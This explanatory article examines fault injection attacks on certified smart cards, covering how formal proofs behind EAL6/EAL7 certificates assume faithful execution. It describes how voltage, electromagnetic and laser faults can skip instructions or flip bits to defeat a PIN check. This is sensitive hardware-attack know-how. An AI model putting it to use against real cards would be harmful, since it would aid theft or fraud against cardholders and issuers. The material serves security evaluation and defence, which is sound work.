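# Fault injection attacks on formally certified smart cards and secure elements

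## Secure chips and their certificates

A smart card contains a small computer, usually a single chip that stores secret keys and computes with them. Payment cards and electronic passports work this way. This chip is one form of secure element, a chip built to keep secrets and run sensitive code even when an attacker holds it. Other forms are found in phones and USB login tokens. Many secure elements are certified under Common Criteria, the international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products and public bodies certify them. Some of these certificates require a mathematical proof about part of the product's security. Fault injection is a physical attack in which someone deliberately disturbs the chip while it is running, for instance with a very short drop in its supply voltage, to make it compute something wrong.

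### What the chip protects, and from whom

The European manufacturers Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote the common security requirements for these chips. Their *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025) lists PINs, balances, personal data files, access rights and cryptographic keys as typical contents. Some of these, such as keys, must stay secret. In a payment, for example, the terminal sends the card a fresh number, and the card uses its key to compute a reply. Only the reply leaves the chip, but anyone who extracted the key could build a second card that gives the same replies. Other contents, such as a prepaid balance or the number of PIN attempts remaining, need not be secret, but nobody may change them without permission. The chip's software also needs protection, both in memory and while it runs.

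The four manufacturers assume that normally nobody controls the chip or its surroundings once the product is in use, whereas a bank can keep its servers in a guarded room. The attacker may be a thief with a stolen card or the rightful holder, since the owner of a prepaid travel card would profit from raising its balance. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, described this as a split in trust, in which different and mutually hostile parties may control the processor, data, programs and network of one smart card system. The data on a card may belong to a company that does not want the cardholder to alter or even see them.

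An attacker holding the card has advantages that a remote attacker lacks. They can take as long as they like, buy more cards of the same type, ruin several of them, and open the package. An ordinary contact card has no battery and draws its power from the reader, so whoever owns the reader controls the card's power supply.

### The layers of a product

The silicon is the lowest layer. It contains a processor, volatile and non-volatile memory, input/output circuits, and often a cryptographic coprocessor. Chip designers add protective circuitry, such as shields against tampering and sensors that react to abnormal conditions.

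The chip's manufacturer also supplies firmware. Some of it is used only to test the chip in the factory, and evaluators must verify that nobody can abuse this part later. The rest remains in use, for example as a library of cryptographic functions or as a loader that installs further software. An operating system runs on top of the firmware. It manages the memory and communicates with the card reader. On many cards it includes a Java Card virtual machine, which runs several applications and keeps them apart, so that a loyalty application cannot read the keys of a payment application on the same card. The applications form the top layer.

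These layers usually come from different companies. *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1*, a listener's notes on a talk by Victor Lomné of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the usual sequence. A card maker buys a new security chip, puts an operating system on it (often a Java Card one) and seeks a certificate for the combination. The card maker's customers then write applications and apply for certification again.

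Each layer depends on the others. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales list two major security features of a chip, which are to guard the contents of its memories and to "maintain the correct execution of the software residing on the Security IC" (integrated circuit). They assume in turn that the software running on the chip treats critical data as the application requires. Application programmers rely on correct execution in every line of code, mostly without thinking about it.

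### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A certificate applies to a target of evaluation, the exact hardware and software that the evaluators examined. Under Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022), the target may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. The only condition is that nobody may present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. This matters for layered products. Oracle's protection profile for the Java Card platform, for example, excludes applications from the scope of the platform's embedded software. A buyer therefore learns little about a payment application from the certificate of the platform it runs on.

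The claims appear in the security target, the document that states what the product does, which threats it protects against and under which assumptions. Evaluators check the claims but not the assumptions about the product's surroundings. The standard treats everything outside the target of evaluation as part of the operational environment, which evaluators assume is correct. Judging what a certificate is worth therefore requires reading the assumptions as closely as the claims.

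Security targets for common types of product usually start from a template called a protection profile, and the four manufacturers' document is the current one for security chips. Laboratories will therefore judge these companies' chips by a profile the companies wrote themselves, although the trade association Eurosmart (2026) reports that the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had to certify it before it could take effect. The profile follows the 2022 text of Common Criteria, but ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, has since published a newer edition of the part that contains the assurance levels.

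The developer of a product gives a laboratory the evidence for its evaluation, including design documents and, where necessary, source code. The laboratory examines this evidence, tests samples and writes a report. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for this process. Its January 2025 version forbids developers to assess themselves. The certificate or its accompanying report must state whether the certificate covers the entire product or only parts of it. A certificate normally lasts at most five years, and its holder promises to sell only products "strictly identical" to the certified one.

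Cards usually undergo composite evaluation, in which a laboratory evaluates software together with an already certified chip and reuses the chip's results. According to BSI's *PP 0084*, the software's developer decides whether the chip suits the product, and the evaluators can then concentrate on the software. The chip's laboratory prepares a report for them on the attack paths it considered, the tests it ran and how well the countermeasures held. Reusing the results avoids repeating expensive physical tests, but an error in the chip's evaluation, or advice to programmers that the software's developer overlooks, carries over into every product built on that chip.

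### Two scales in one label

Manufacturers advertise their chips with labels such as "EAL6+". The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, runs from 1 to 7 and expresses how rigorously the developer worked and how deeply the evaluators looked. It does not measure how hard the chip is to break. At EAL4, the evaluators examine a modular design and the implementation of the security functions. At EAL5, the developer must describe the design semi-formally, in a restricted notation with a defined meaning. EAL6 adds a formal security policy model, which is a mathematical model of the product's security rules with a proof that the modelled behaviour obeys them. EAL7 requires still more formal work, and Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) restricts its practical use to products with a narrow range of security functions.

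Resistance to attack has its own five-level scale, AVA_VAN, short for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis. Evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, and the level sets how capable an attacker they must assume. They measure this capability as attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment that an attack needs. The top level, AVA_VAN.5, requires a product to withstand attackers with high attack potential in laboratory tests.

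What makes the two scales so easy to confuse is that every EAL is a package of requirements, and one of the requirements in the package is an AVA_VAN level:

| Level | Name in the standard | AVA_VAN level in the package | What the vulnerability analysis covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Attackers with basic potential |
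| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Attackers with basic potential |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Attackers with enhanced-basic potential |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Attackers with moderate potential |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | Attackers with high potential |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | Attackers with high potential |

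A developer may add requirements to a package or replace one with a stricter version. The plus sign in the label shows that this was done, but not which requirements were added or replaced. The current profile for security chips requires at least EAL4 with three additions: stricter security at the development sites, a procedure for dealing with reported flaws, and AVA_VAN.5. A firewall whose developer took EAL4 and added only the procedure for flaws would also be labelled "EAL4+". Its evaluators could stop at AVA_VAN.3, two levels lower than the chip's evaluators, who had to consider attackers of high potential.

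Conversely, chips with different labels can meet the same requirement for attack resistance. *Comparing certificates*, a page from sec-certs, a public collection of certification data, includes an Infineon smart card chip certified at EAL6 with one addition, for the handling of flaws. sec-certs also lists an Infineon chip at EAL5 with two additions, site security and AVA_VAN.5. Both chips had to meet the same requirement in the attack tests because EAL6 already contains AVA_VAN.5. The first chip also has a more rigorous development record, including the formal model.

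European law has started to treat the EAL and AVA_VAN scales separately. Under the European Commission's regulation, a certificate's official grade depends only on its AVA_VAN level, with levels 1 and 2 graded "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 graded "high". This is an improvement on an EAL number alone, but "high" still includes products that only had to resist attackers of enhanced-basic potential. The label that a manufacturer may put on the product must also show the AVA_VAN level. For hardware that protects the keys of a digital identity wallet, the certification rules published on EUR-Lex specify both an EAL4 evaluation and a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5.

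The difference between the EAL and AVA_VAN scales matters for fault injection. The mathematical proof is part of the design evidence covered by EAL, while AVA_VAN covers attack tests, such as pointing a laser at the chip. According to *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1*, the laboratories run this kind of test on every smart card chip they evaluate. A high rating on one scale cannot make up for a gap on the other. Even a chip with the highest AVA_VAN rating may still have what the standard calls residual vulnerabilities, which only an attacker with more potential than the evaluation assumed could exploit.

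### A PIN check

A very small program is enough to show what is at stake. A card receives a PIN from the reader, compares it with the stored one, keeps count of failures and unlocks if the two match:

```
1  if tries_left == 0: stop
2  tries_left = tries_left - 1
3  if entered_pin != stored_pin: stop
4  tries_left = 3
5  unlock()
```

The counter starts at three and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. Line 1 ends the program if no tries remain. Line 2 deducts a try before the card checks the PIN, because otherwise a thief could cut the power between the check and the deduction and guess again without losing a try. Line 3 ends the program if the PIN is wrong. Lines 4 and 5 run only if the PIN is correct, and they restore the counter and unlock the card.

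The card never unlocks for a wrong PIN, and after three wrong entries in a row it makes no further comparison. Someone who guesses a four-digit PIN at random therefore has a 3 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it. Because the code is only five lines long, a careful reader can confirm both properties by going through the cases. The code on a real card is far longer, and a formal proof can confirm such properties more reliably than a reader can.

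Such reasoning assumes that line 3 runs after line 2 and that the comparison gives the right result. But the chip executes these lines, and the attacker has physical control of the chip. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, includes the instruction skip among the errors that researchers study. After an instruction skip, the program continues as if one instruction had not been there.

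A proof can establish that these five lines never unlock the card for a wrong PIN, provided that the chip executes them as written. That guarantee does not apply when the person holding the chip can make it execute them incorrectly.

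## What the formal proofs cover and what they assume

The guarantee for the PIN check depended on the chip executing five lines of code as written. The proofs behind EAL6 and EAL7 certificates depend on the same condition, although the programs are much longer and software checks the proofs. How much this condition matters depends on what the developer proved and which description of the product the proof covers.

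### The formal work at EAL6 and EAL7

A developer aiming for a high assurance level describes the same security functions several times, in increasing detail. The security target lists the requirements, the functional specification describes how the functions behave at their interfaces, the design divides them into modules, and the source code implements them. The developer also writes a formal security policy model.

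At EAL6, only the security policy model has to be formal. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a formal specification of the interfaces and a formal presentation of the high-level design, according to the *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine Common Criteria / ISO 15408 Security Target* (2025) from Thales, a French electronics group that makes smart card software and chips. The document also reproduces the standard's wording for the policy model, which requires the developer to name the policies the model covers and identify the security requirements that make up each policy. If the functional specification is formal, the developer must prove that it corresponds to the model. Otherwise a "demonstration" is enough, which in Common Criteria means an argument less rigorous than a proof.

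The standard leaves the choice of policies blank for the developer to fill in. Thales notes that this is the only such blank in the EAL7 requirements it had to meet. Two products with the same label can therefore come with proofs of quite different properties, and only the security target shows which ones.

Beckert, Bruns and Grebing pointed out in *Mind the Gap* that Common Criteria does not require verification of the implementation and that certification practice largely neglected it. A developer can satisfy the standard without proving the source code correct, by using proofs about models and a careful mapping from the lowest model to the code.

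Card makers had practical reasons for stopping at the models. Chetali (2008), of the card maker Gemalto, described two ways to connect a formal model to C code. The first was to generate the code from a formal specification, but card makers wanted certificates for code they already had, and generated code could be too slow or too large for a card. The second was to derive a formal model from the existing code, but this method did not cover all features of C and produced complicated models. Her colleagues Andronick and Nguyen (2008), in *Certifying an Embedded Remote Method Invocation Protocol*, refined the specification of one communication protocol into a formal functional specification and then a formal high-level design. They built both on an existing formal model of the whole Java Card virtual machine. Gemalto obtained a certificate with some EAL7 components in 2007, and a full EAL7 certificate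 followed in 2013.

### The theorem and its premise

Most of these proofs have the same structure. The model has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a transition relation, written →, that defines the allowed steps between states. A trace is a sequence of states s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … that begins in a starting state. The theorem is that every trace satisfies the policy.

The meaning of a program's instructions determines its transition relation. In 2001, Barthe and colleagues gave the Java Card platform a machine-checked definition of its instructions' meaning, which they considered well suited to security properties stated over execution traces.

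The PIN check is small enough to write out in full. A state consists of the line about to run, the number of tries left (t), the entered PIN (e), the stored PIN (p) and whether the card is unlocked (u). At the start, line 1 is about to run and u is false. The transition relation has seven rows:

| Line about to run | Condition | Change | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 0 | none | stop |
| 1 | t > 0 | none | 2 |
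| 2 | none | t becomes t − 1 | 3 |
| 3 | e ≠ p | none | stop |
| 3 | e = p | none | 4 |
| 4 | none | t becomes 3 | 5 |
| 5 | none | u becomes true | end |

The policy is that no trace reaches a state in which u is true unless the comparison at line 3 found e = p. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that e equals p whenever the next line is 4, 5 or "end", and that u is true only at "end". Both parts are true at the start. The program can reach line 4 only from line 3 with e = p, and no row changes e or p afterwards. Only line 5 makes u true, and it leads to "end", where e equals p, so the card is unlocked only if the PINs match.

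This argument covers all 10,000 possible entries at once, which makes proof attractive. For a virtual machine, the equivalent theorem covers every application that an attacker could write and load, which is more than any test laboratory could try, provided the application meets the stated conditions.

But the argument uses only the seven rows, so it applies to a physical card only if every step the card can take matches one of them. In symbols, this premise is C ⊆ →, where C is the set of steps the card can take. If a disturbance lets the card go from line 3 to line 4 with e ≠ p, the theorem is still true of the table but no longer applies to the card. A proof could account for this step only if someone first added it to the table, and the policy would then be false for these five lines.

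A real product has more layers between the table and the silicon. If the proof is about C source code, the transition relation comes from the definition of the C language. The compiler must then translate the code faithfully, and the processor must execute the result faithfully.

### One product in detail

The best documented recent case is MultiApp V5.1, a Java Card product for which Thales supplies electronic passport, identity card and login token applications. ANSSI (2026) certified its virtual machine at EAL7 in February 2026, after the French laboratory CEA-Leti evaluated it. The previous version, V5.0, has had an EAL7 certificate since October 2022, according to sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.0 Java Card Virtual Machine*.

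ANSSI states that the EAL7 evaluation covers only the interpreter, while a separate certificate covers the whole Java Card platform at EAL6 with one addition. Java Card applications, called applets, consist of bytecode instructions for the virtual machine rather than the processor. The interpreter is a loop that fetches the next bytecode instruction and calls the C function that carries it out.

#### The isolation property

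Thales modeled the firewall, the part of the virtual machine that keeps applets apart. Each installed package of applets has a context, which works as an ownership label, and each object in memory belongs to a context. Exactly one context is active at any moment. An applet may ordinarily read, change or call a persistent object only if the object belongs to the active context.

Thales lists controlled exceptions for cases where applets have to cooperate. An applet can offer selected functions to others through a special interface, and every applet can use certain global arrays, such as the buffer for messages between the card and the reader. A further rule prevents an applet from storing a reference to that buffer, which it could otherwise use later to read or alter another applet's messages. Only the virtual machine may change the active context, since an applet that could do so would pass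 every ownership check.

In the theorem, the states are the contents of the card's memory and the steps are bytecode instructions. Under the policy, no sequence of instructions may let one applet access another's data except by the permitted routes.

#### The proof about the C code

Thales proved this about the C code of the virtual machine, which is more than the standard requires. *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) describes the method, which uses Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. Engineers write a contract above each C function, stating what must be true when the function starts and what will be true when it ends. The tool generates logical formulas called proof obligations from the code and the contract, and automatic theorem provers try to prove them. When one function calls another, the tool relies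 on the called function's contract, so each function can be proved separately.

Robles, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018) observed in *MetAcsl* that contracts alone give no global view of which security properties a whole software module satisfies. Their tool, MetAcsl, lets an engineer state a rule once for the entire program, for example that only the owner of an object may write to its data. The tool then inserts a check wherever the code writes to memory, or wherever it reads memory if the rule concerns confidentiality. If the provers establish every check, the rule holds for the program.

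Djoudi and Kosmatov illustrate the approach with a simplified version of the function that stores a reference in an array. Its logic runs as follows:

```
1  if the firewall forbids this access: return
2  if the array is temporary: write to temporary memory
3  otherwise: write to persistent memory
```

The contract requires the memory to be well organised before the function runs. It guarantees that the memory will still be well organised afterwards and that the function will not have changed the headers of existing objects, which hold their administrative data. The proofs of such functions are used in a proof about the interpreter's main loop, where these properties serve as invariants, as the statement about e and p did for the PIN check. As in the PIN check, only a single conditional return prevents an attacker from reaching the protected operation.

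The work took years and grew with the code. Kosmatov, in *Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C*, reported over 7,000 lines of C and over 52,000 proof obligations for the version presented in 2021, all of them proved. By 2024 the figures from Djoudi and Kosmatov were:

| Item | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,000 lines in 400 functions |
| Annotations written by hand | 40,000 lines |
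| Global rules for MetAcsl | 50 |
| Annotations generated from those rules | 700,000 lines |
| Proof obligations | 80,000 |
| Time to rerun all proofs | 5 hours |

Engineers wrote about five lines of annotation for every line of C. The tool's built-in simplifier proved about 80% of the proof obligations, and external provers proved 19%. The remaining 1%, about a thousand, needed proof scripts. These numbers predate the 2026 certificate, so the certified code may differ somewhat. In *Towards the formal certification of security products*, CEA-List, the institute that develops Frama-C, credits its extensions to the tool with enabling Thales to move from EAL6 to EAL7.

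Using the annotated C code as the formal model improves on proofs about models alone, because nobody has to show that a separate model matches the program. *Proof of Security Properties* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) reported that ANSSI accepted this approach and that evaluators found the link between the security mechanisms and the model straightforward. The proof would very probably have exposed any mistake in the C code that violated one of the proved rules.

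#### What remained outside

The proof has limits unrelated to physical attacks. Thales excludes the installation and deletion of applets, the programming interfaces that applets call, and the selection of the applet that runs first. The model also covers only one execution of the virtual machine at a time. An attack that exploited applet installation would fall outside the theorem, although evaluators should have looked for such an attack in the EAL6 evaluation of the whole platform.

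The proof assumes some premises without proving them. In the array example of Djoudi and Kosmatov, the contract assumes that the reference to be stored is valid or empty. The justification is bytecode verification, which checks that an applet contains only legal instructions, does not forge references and does not jump outside its own methods. Most cards lack the memory and computing power to make all these checks while an applet runs, so Thales assumes that the applet is verified on another computer before loading. A digital signature then protects the verified file on its way to the card. This works against a malicious applet, but a check made before loading cannot detect a reference that is corrupted on the card during execution.

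The proved code may also differ from the code on the card. Djoudi and Kosmatov acknowledge that they had to make limited changes to parts of the code because Frama-C could not handle some features of C. Unless the card contains the changed version, someone has to argue that the two versions behave alike. The compiler could also introduce differences when it translates the source code.

Finally, people have to judge whether the theorem is the right one to prove, because a prover can confirm that a conclusion follows from a hypothesis but not that the hypothesis is true of a physical card. Djoudi and Kosmatov describe this as the evaluator's job, which includes checking that the hypotheses, the memory model and the formal properties are consistent and representative of the product.

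### What Thales assumes about the chip

The security target contains only two items under the heading "Assumptions", and neither concerns the chip. One is that somebody verifies all bytecode before it runs. The other is that applets loaded after the card's release contain no native code, which runs directly on the processor and could bypass the virtual machine.

The reliance on the chip appears under a different heading, among the objectives for the operational environment. These are duties that something other than the target of evaluation has to fulfil. Several of them fall to what Thales calls the smart card platform, by which it means the chip together with the operating system. The table sets them beside the other conditions that matter most for the proof:

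| Condition | Where it appears | What has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| All bytecode is valid | Assumption and objective | Verification before loading |
| Applets loaded later contain no native code | Assumption and objective | Rules for loading applets |
| Security functions keep operating correctly | Objective | The environment, with support from chip and operating system |
| Nothing bypasses or alters the security functions from below | Objective | Chip and operating system |
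| Low-level cryptography is secure | Objective | Chip and operating system |
| An update to a stored value happens completely or not at all | Objective | Chip and operating system |
| Memory has a fixed structure and access controls | Objective | Chip and operating system |
| The card returns to a secure state after a loss of power | Objective | Chip and operating system |
| Execution is free of disturbance | A phrase in the description of security features | No separate assumption or objective |

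The last row gives the premise that code executes faithfully. Thales does not include it in the numbered assumptions, but writes that the virtual machine and the isolation of applets guarantee that application code operates as specified "in absence of perturbations".

The objective against bypassing can reasonably be read to cover fault attacks, since a voltage glitch that makes the processor skip the firewall's check has bypassed a security function. On this reading, the chip and the operating system are responsible for resisting faults, and the proof assumes that they do. The only interruptions that the objectives describe concretely are a loss of power and the removal of the card from the reader. In both cases execution stops and the card recovers at the next start, whereas after a successful glitch the card continues with a wrong result.

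Almost all the threats in the document involve a hostile applet, or someone who alters an applet file on its way to the card. Thales defines the protection of code and data in terms of "logical attacks at runtime". It took its functional requirements from the Java Card protection profile, but in the EAL7 evaluation it marked as "Not used" the requirements for resisting physical attack, preserving a secure state after a failure, and monitoring the integrity of stored data.

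Those requirements belong to the evaluation of the whole platform. The target is narrower because a complete proof about everything on the card would be far more work. Thales also lists the chip's own defences, which include sensors for abnormal operating conditions, mechanisms that detect illegal instructions or a diverted flow of execution, an active shield over the circuitry, and alarms that trigger an interrupt or a reset.

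The EAL7 certificate also takes some account of physical attacks. EAL7 includes AVA_VAN.5, and ANSSI confirms that the laboratory rated attack resistance on the scale for smart cards, which is stricter than the standard's default. The proof establishes that the policy cannot be violated if execution is faithful, whereas the attack tests show that experts with limited time and equipment did not find a practical attack.

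### Formal models of the chip itself

A proof about the hardware does not seem to supply the missing premise. Many chips, including the Thales AQUARIUS chip under MultiApp V5.1, have EAL6+ certificates, so their developers also had to produce formal security policy models. CLEARSY, a French contractor that builds such models for microelectronics companies, describes them in *Common Criteria standard* (2026) as covering a system's data and behaviour and the properties expected of it, which makes them the same kind of object as the table for the PIN check.

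Some chip functions suit formal proof very well. According to Thales, AQUARIUS passes through boot, test and user modes, each with its own access rights to registers and memory, and it cannot return to test mode after release. A memory protection unit controls which parts of memory a program may use, and the mechanism for loading software locks after use. Each of these is a rule about permitted steps between states, so one can write it as a transition relation and prove, for example, that no sequence of commands leads from user mode back to test mode.

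Defences against faults are harder to model formally. A model can specify that the chip resets whenever a sensor raises an alarm, and a proof can show that no secret leaves the chip after the alarm. But whether the sensor reacts to a particular pulse at a particular spot depends on analogue electronics, temperature and manufacturing variation. A model that includes "the sensor detects the disturbance" as a rule assumes that the sensor will react, so engineers have to measure whether it does in attack tests.

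A formal model of the chip establishes the premise C ⊆ → only if its transition relation includes everything an attacker could make the silicon do. The standard does not require this, since the developer decides which policies the model covers.

### How the software and chip evaluations depend on each other

Composite evaluation connects the software's proof with the chip's test results. For MultiApp V5.1, the evaluators reused the results for AQUARIUS, and Thales compared the chip's security requirements with those of its own software one by one and found no contradictions. The guide for composite evaluation sorts the chip's requirements into three groups: those the software does not use, those that provide a service to the software, and those that protect the product as a whole against attack. For example, random number generation is a service that the software calls, while a supply voltage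 sensor protects the whole product even though no applet calls it.

Consistency between two lists of requirements shows only that the chip is claimed to provide the kind of protection the software needs. That protection may still be insufficient for some lines of code on which the proof depends.

The chip's security also depends on the software. A chip maker issues guidance on how to program the chip securely, and the chip's test results apply to products that follow it. Thales therefore requires its developers to follow the recommendations in the platform's user guidance. For instance, if an alarm triggers an interrupt, the software has to respond correctly, or the chip can leak its secrets even though it detected the disturbance.

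ANSSI also makes the certificate conditional on rules for applets. Developers must follow the platform's programming constraints, verification authorities must check applets against them, and the protection for loading new applets must be active. An applet that handles PINs thus relies on the virtual machine, which relies on the chip, and the chip's resistance depends partly on how the applet and the virtual machine use it.

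In this case Thales makes both the software and the chip, so its engineers can settle misunderstandings within one company. More often, separate companies write the guidance and the code, and the laboratory that examines the combined product has to catch any misunderstanding between them. The proof does not help the laboratory find a missing countermeasure. Suppose the chip maker advises programmers to compare a PIN twice, so that skipping one instruction is not enough to unlock the card. In the table for the PIN check, the second comparison does not change which PINs unlock the card, because the first has already rejected every wrong one. The theorem therefore holds with or without the second comparison, and every proof obligation still succeeds if a programmer forgets it or a compiler removes it as redundant.

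## How voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults change execution

The theorem about the PIN check applies to a card only while every step the card takes is in the table of permitted steps. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) describes the physical conditions this requires. A processor carries out its instructions correctly only if its circuits switch in time and at the right voltage levels, which requires a normal supply voltage, temperature and electromagnetic environment. Someone who controls any of these conditions can change what a program does without modifying its code.

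### Voltage glitches

A digital chip works in time with a clock signal. At each tick, small storage circuits called flip-flops take in new values and hold them until the next tick. Between ticks, the values pass through logic gates, which compute the next ones. A flip-flop needs its input to be steady for a moment before the tick, known as the set-up time. The chip therefore works correctly only if, on every path between two flip-flops,

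delay through the gates + set-up time ≤ time between ticks.

When the supply voltage drops, the gates switch more slowly. If they don't finish in time for the next clock tick, the flip-flop may store the value from the previous step or a half-computed one. If its input is changing at the tick, the flip-flop can also get stuck briefly between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues compare this condition, called metastability, to a ball on top of a hill that may roll down either side. Metastability is one reason the same glitch can have different results on different attempts.

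Other disturbances violate the same inequality. A clock glitch shortens the time between two ticks, and heat lengthens the delay. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults. Even a short rise in voltage can violate the inequality, because the supply then oscillates and dips below its normal level. A chip that generates its own clock signal is not exposed to clock glitches through the external contact, but it still needs a power supply, which an attacker can try to disturb.

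The supply voltage reaches the whole chip, so an attacker can choose when a voltage glitch happens but not where. The circuit paths with the least time to spare fail first. According to Yuce and colleagues, the number of wrong bits grows gradually with the strength of the disturbance. This matters because an attacker usually wants one small error in a program that keeps running, and a strong disturbance tends to crash it.

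### Electromagnetic pulses

To cause an electromagnetic fault, the attacker holds a small coil above the chip and sends a short pulse of current through the coil. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the chip's wiring, mostly under the coil. The attacker can therefore disturb one region of the chip more than the others, usually without opening the package.

Researchers have proposed two explanations for how these currents cause faults. They may disturb the local supply and make the gates too slow, as a voltage glitch does, or they may disrupt the flip-flops while these are sampling their inputs. Liu and colleagues report experiments suggesting that both effects can occur in the same attack. The distinction affects which disturbances a defender has to look for, because slow gates cause faults only on paths with little time to spare, while disrupted sampling can also cause them on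 short paths.

### Laser light

Light of a suitable wavelength frees electric charges in silicon. In most places the charges recombine without effect, but at certain junctions in a switched-off transistor, an electric field pulls them apart and a short current flows as if the transistor had switched on. This current can flip the output of the transistor's logic gate.

The effect of a laser pulse depends on where the light falls. In a logic gate, the wrong value lasts about as long as the pulse and does harm only if a flip-flop samples it in that time. A memory cell consists of two inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, connected so that each holds the other's output steady. If the light flips one inverter's output, the other's flips too, and the cell holds the wrong bit until the program writes to it again.

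Engineers had used lasers to imitate the effects of radiation on electronics since 1965, but in 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson reported in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* that they could find no publication about using light to control what a chip does. They tried it on a common microcontroller with 68 bytes of working memory. They opened the package, filled the memory with known values, exposed it through a microscope to light from a second-hand camera flash that had cost $30, and read the memory back. By limiting the light to a small spot, they could change any single bit they chose. Light on one spot in a memory cell set the bit to 0, and light on another set it to 1.

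Skorobogatov and Anderson called the technique semi-invasive because the attacker opens the package but does not damage the silicon or make electrical contact with it. Until then, attackers had mostly had to choose between glitches, which many chips already resisted, and expensive laboratory work on the chip's wiring. The experiment used an ordinary microcontroller without a smart card's defences, so it showed that the attack could work but not how well certified chips of the time would have resisted it. The researchers delayed their announcement until they had a defence to propose.

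Transistors are now much smaller than the narrowest practical laser spot. According to Dutertre (2018), in *Hardware attacks*, a spot one micrometre wide covered a single transistor of a typical secure chip in 2002 and a whole logic gate by 2018. A beam wider than its target can still cause a precise fault. In *How to Flip a Bit?*, Agoyan, Dutertre and colleagues (2010) repeatedly changed one bit of a stored encryption key with a beam that also hit neighbouring cells. They fired after the program had finished using the neighbouring values. They expected cheap lasers to become inadequate as chips shrank, but warned programmers to protect small items such as flags, counters and pointers in the meantime.

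### Comparing the methods

The table combines the precision ratings of Yuce and colleagues with the equipment classes in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide for evaluators published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency. "Standard" equipment costs up to €10,000, "specialized" equipment up to €200,000, and "bespoke" equipment more than that.

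| | Voltage glitch | Electromagnetic pulse | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in place | None, the whole chip is affected | Millimetres | Micrometres |
| Precision in time | High, but less exact than a clock glitch | Nanoseconds | Nanoseconds |
| Preparation of the chip | Access to the supply contact | Usually none | Opening the package, sometimes thinning the silicon |
| Traces left | Usually none on the chip | Usually none | An opened package, sometimes damaged circuits |
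| Class of equipment | Standard | Specialized | Specialized, or standard for a simple flash lamp |

The boundary between the equipment classes is not firm. Liu and colleagues found a commercial electromagnetic tool for about $4,000. It would count as standard equipment by price alone, but ENISA lists electromagnetic workstations as specialized. ENISA expects to revise its lists as tools become cheaper.

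Laser equipment costs more and needs an opened chip, but it gives the attacker the finest control over which circuit fails. Opening the package is a weak obstacle for an attacker who owns the smart card, but it matters more to one who wants to return a borrowed card unnoticed.

### Fault models

Few people who write or analyse software can work with junction currents and gate delays. They use a fault model, a statement of which errors an attacker can cause, where, when and how many. It has four parameters:

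- *Effect* is what goes wrong, such as a bit that becomes 1 or an instruction that has no effect.
- *Place* is the part of the chip or program in which it goes wrong.
- *Time* is the moment in the run, for example the third pass through a loop.
- *Number* is how many bits a fault changes and how many faults the attacker can cause in one run.

A fault model that allows one skipped instruction per run, anywhere in the program and at any time, is complete in this sense. "The chip may malfunction" is too vague, because nobody could say which programs would withstand it.

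ENISA lists the effects that evaluators should expect faults to have on a chip running software. The right-hand column shows what each would do to the PIN check, whose five lines test for remaining tries, deduct one, compare the PINs, restore the counter and unlock the card.

| Effect | What changes | Possible result in the PIN check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered read | The memory is intact, but a wrong value arrives at the processor | The comparison uses a wrong number in place of the stored PIN |
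| Altered register or working memory | A wrong value remains until the program overwrites it | The processor's record of the comparison changes from "different" to "equal" |
| Skipped instruction | One instruction has no effect | The program never acts on a failed comparison |
| Replaced instruction | The processor executes a different instruction | Line 2 adds a try and does not deduct one |
| Inverted test | The program takes the wrong branch | The card rejects the right PIN and accepts a wrong one |
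| Jump | Execution continues somewhere else | The program goes from line 1 straight to line 5 |
| Calculation error | The result of an operation is wrong | The new number of tries is too high |
| Counter rolled back | A value in permanent memory returns to an earlier state | The thief regains used tries |

A counter can roll back if the voltage is too low while the chip writes a new count to permanent memory. The memory cell may then hold only a marginal charge, which can later be read as the old value. ENISA also lists interference with random numbers, such as forcing the generator to produce only ones. It considers errors in the card's final message to the reader mostly useless to an attacker, because they occur after the security decision and look like ordinary transmission noise.

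The same physical error can produce several of these effects. Yuce and colleagues describe what one flipped bit does in different parts of a simple processor. If the bit is in an instruction just fetched, a different instruction may run. If it is in a number about to be compared, the comparison may give the wrong result. If it is in the circuit that executes a branch, the program may take the wrong branch or jump to a wrong address. If it is in the address of a value in memory, the processor loads an unrelated value, which may differ from the right one in any number of bits. A programmer can therefore tell little from the effect about what happened in the circuit.

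### How often each effect occurs

To learn which fault model fits a chip, researchers disturb it thousands of times and classify the outcomes. The test program has to respond differently to different faults. *EMMap* (2025), for example, uses one program that keeps known patterns with checksums in memory and runs loops with predictable counts. Corrupted data cause a checksum mismatch, a skipped instruction leaves a wrong count, and a hung program sends nothing.

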